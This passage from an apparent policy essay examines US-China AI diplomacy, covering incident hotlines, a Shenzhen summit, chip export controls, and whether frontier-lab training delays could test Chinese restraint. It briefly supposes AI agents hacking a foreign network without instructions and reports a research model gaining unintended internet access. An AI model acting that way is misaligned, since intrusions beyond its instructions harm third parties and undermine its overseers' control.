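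A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could correct the dangerous belief that an accident involving AI was a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network without instructions, Washington could explain that the break-in was an accident. But a government that had ordered the break-in would say the same thing, so Beijing would have little reason to believe the message unless it came with technical records that Chinese investigators could compare with their own.

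Neither country can learn much about the other's aims from the talks. At Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincerely worried, but any country that is behind has an interest in asking the one ahead to be careful. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators were likewise suspicious of Washington and thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

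Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, to cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

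### The American slowdown as a test

A country can also learn about its rival by holding back and watching what the rival does. Harold Brown thought the Cold War had shown that American restraint didn't lead the Soviet Union to hold back, because the Soviets kept building when the United States cut. In late 2026 some American AI companies held back a little.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and will experiment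 with waiting 14 days before using each new one for research on making AI more capable.

Companies made these decisions for safety and security. They were not an offer from Washington to Beijing. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks doing so would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Chinese leaders therefore have little reason to treat the delays as American restraint.

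If China matched the restraint, a leading Chinese company might postpone a large training run and give safety as the reason, or Beijing might require longer testing before release. Finished data centres might stand idle even though their chips had arrived. Signs that China was not holding back would include a state effort to gather scarce chips in one place, emergency funding for the leading laboratories, or officials telling companies to use the delay to catch up.

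Most of these signs would have other explanations. A Chinese company might postpone training because of the new chip restrictions, or because it had no newer American model to learn from. Idle data centres might only mean that China had built too many. A Chinese company that sped up might have planned it months before hearing about the American delay.

A six-week delay is also too short for anyone to measure its effect. Estimates of how far a single Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the American frontier differed by up to four months. Chinese companies follow the best American model, whoever makes it, so a delay at one company may not change their target. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. It would therefore be weak evidence that China would ignore a year-long pause by every American company if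 it does nothing now, or that restraint works if a Chinese company happens to slow down in January.

A better test would last longer and depend on something both sides could observe. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and in August the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The two countries had been negotiating for years, so the announcement may not have been decisive, but each could detect the other's explosions and so could tell whether the other was keeping its word. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a promise to leave a particular data centre switched off for a year if the other country did the same. Outsiders could check the data centre's power use, but not whether its engineers were still improving their algorithms.
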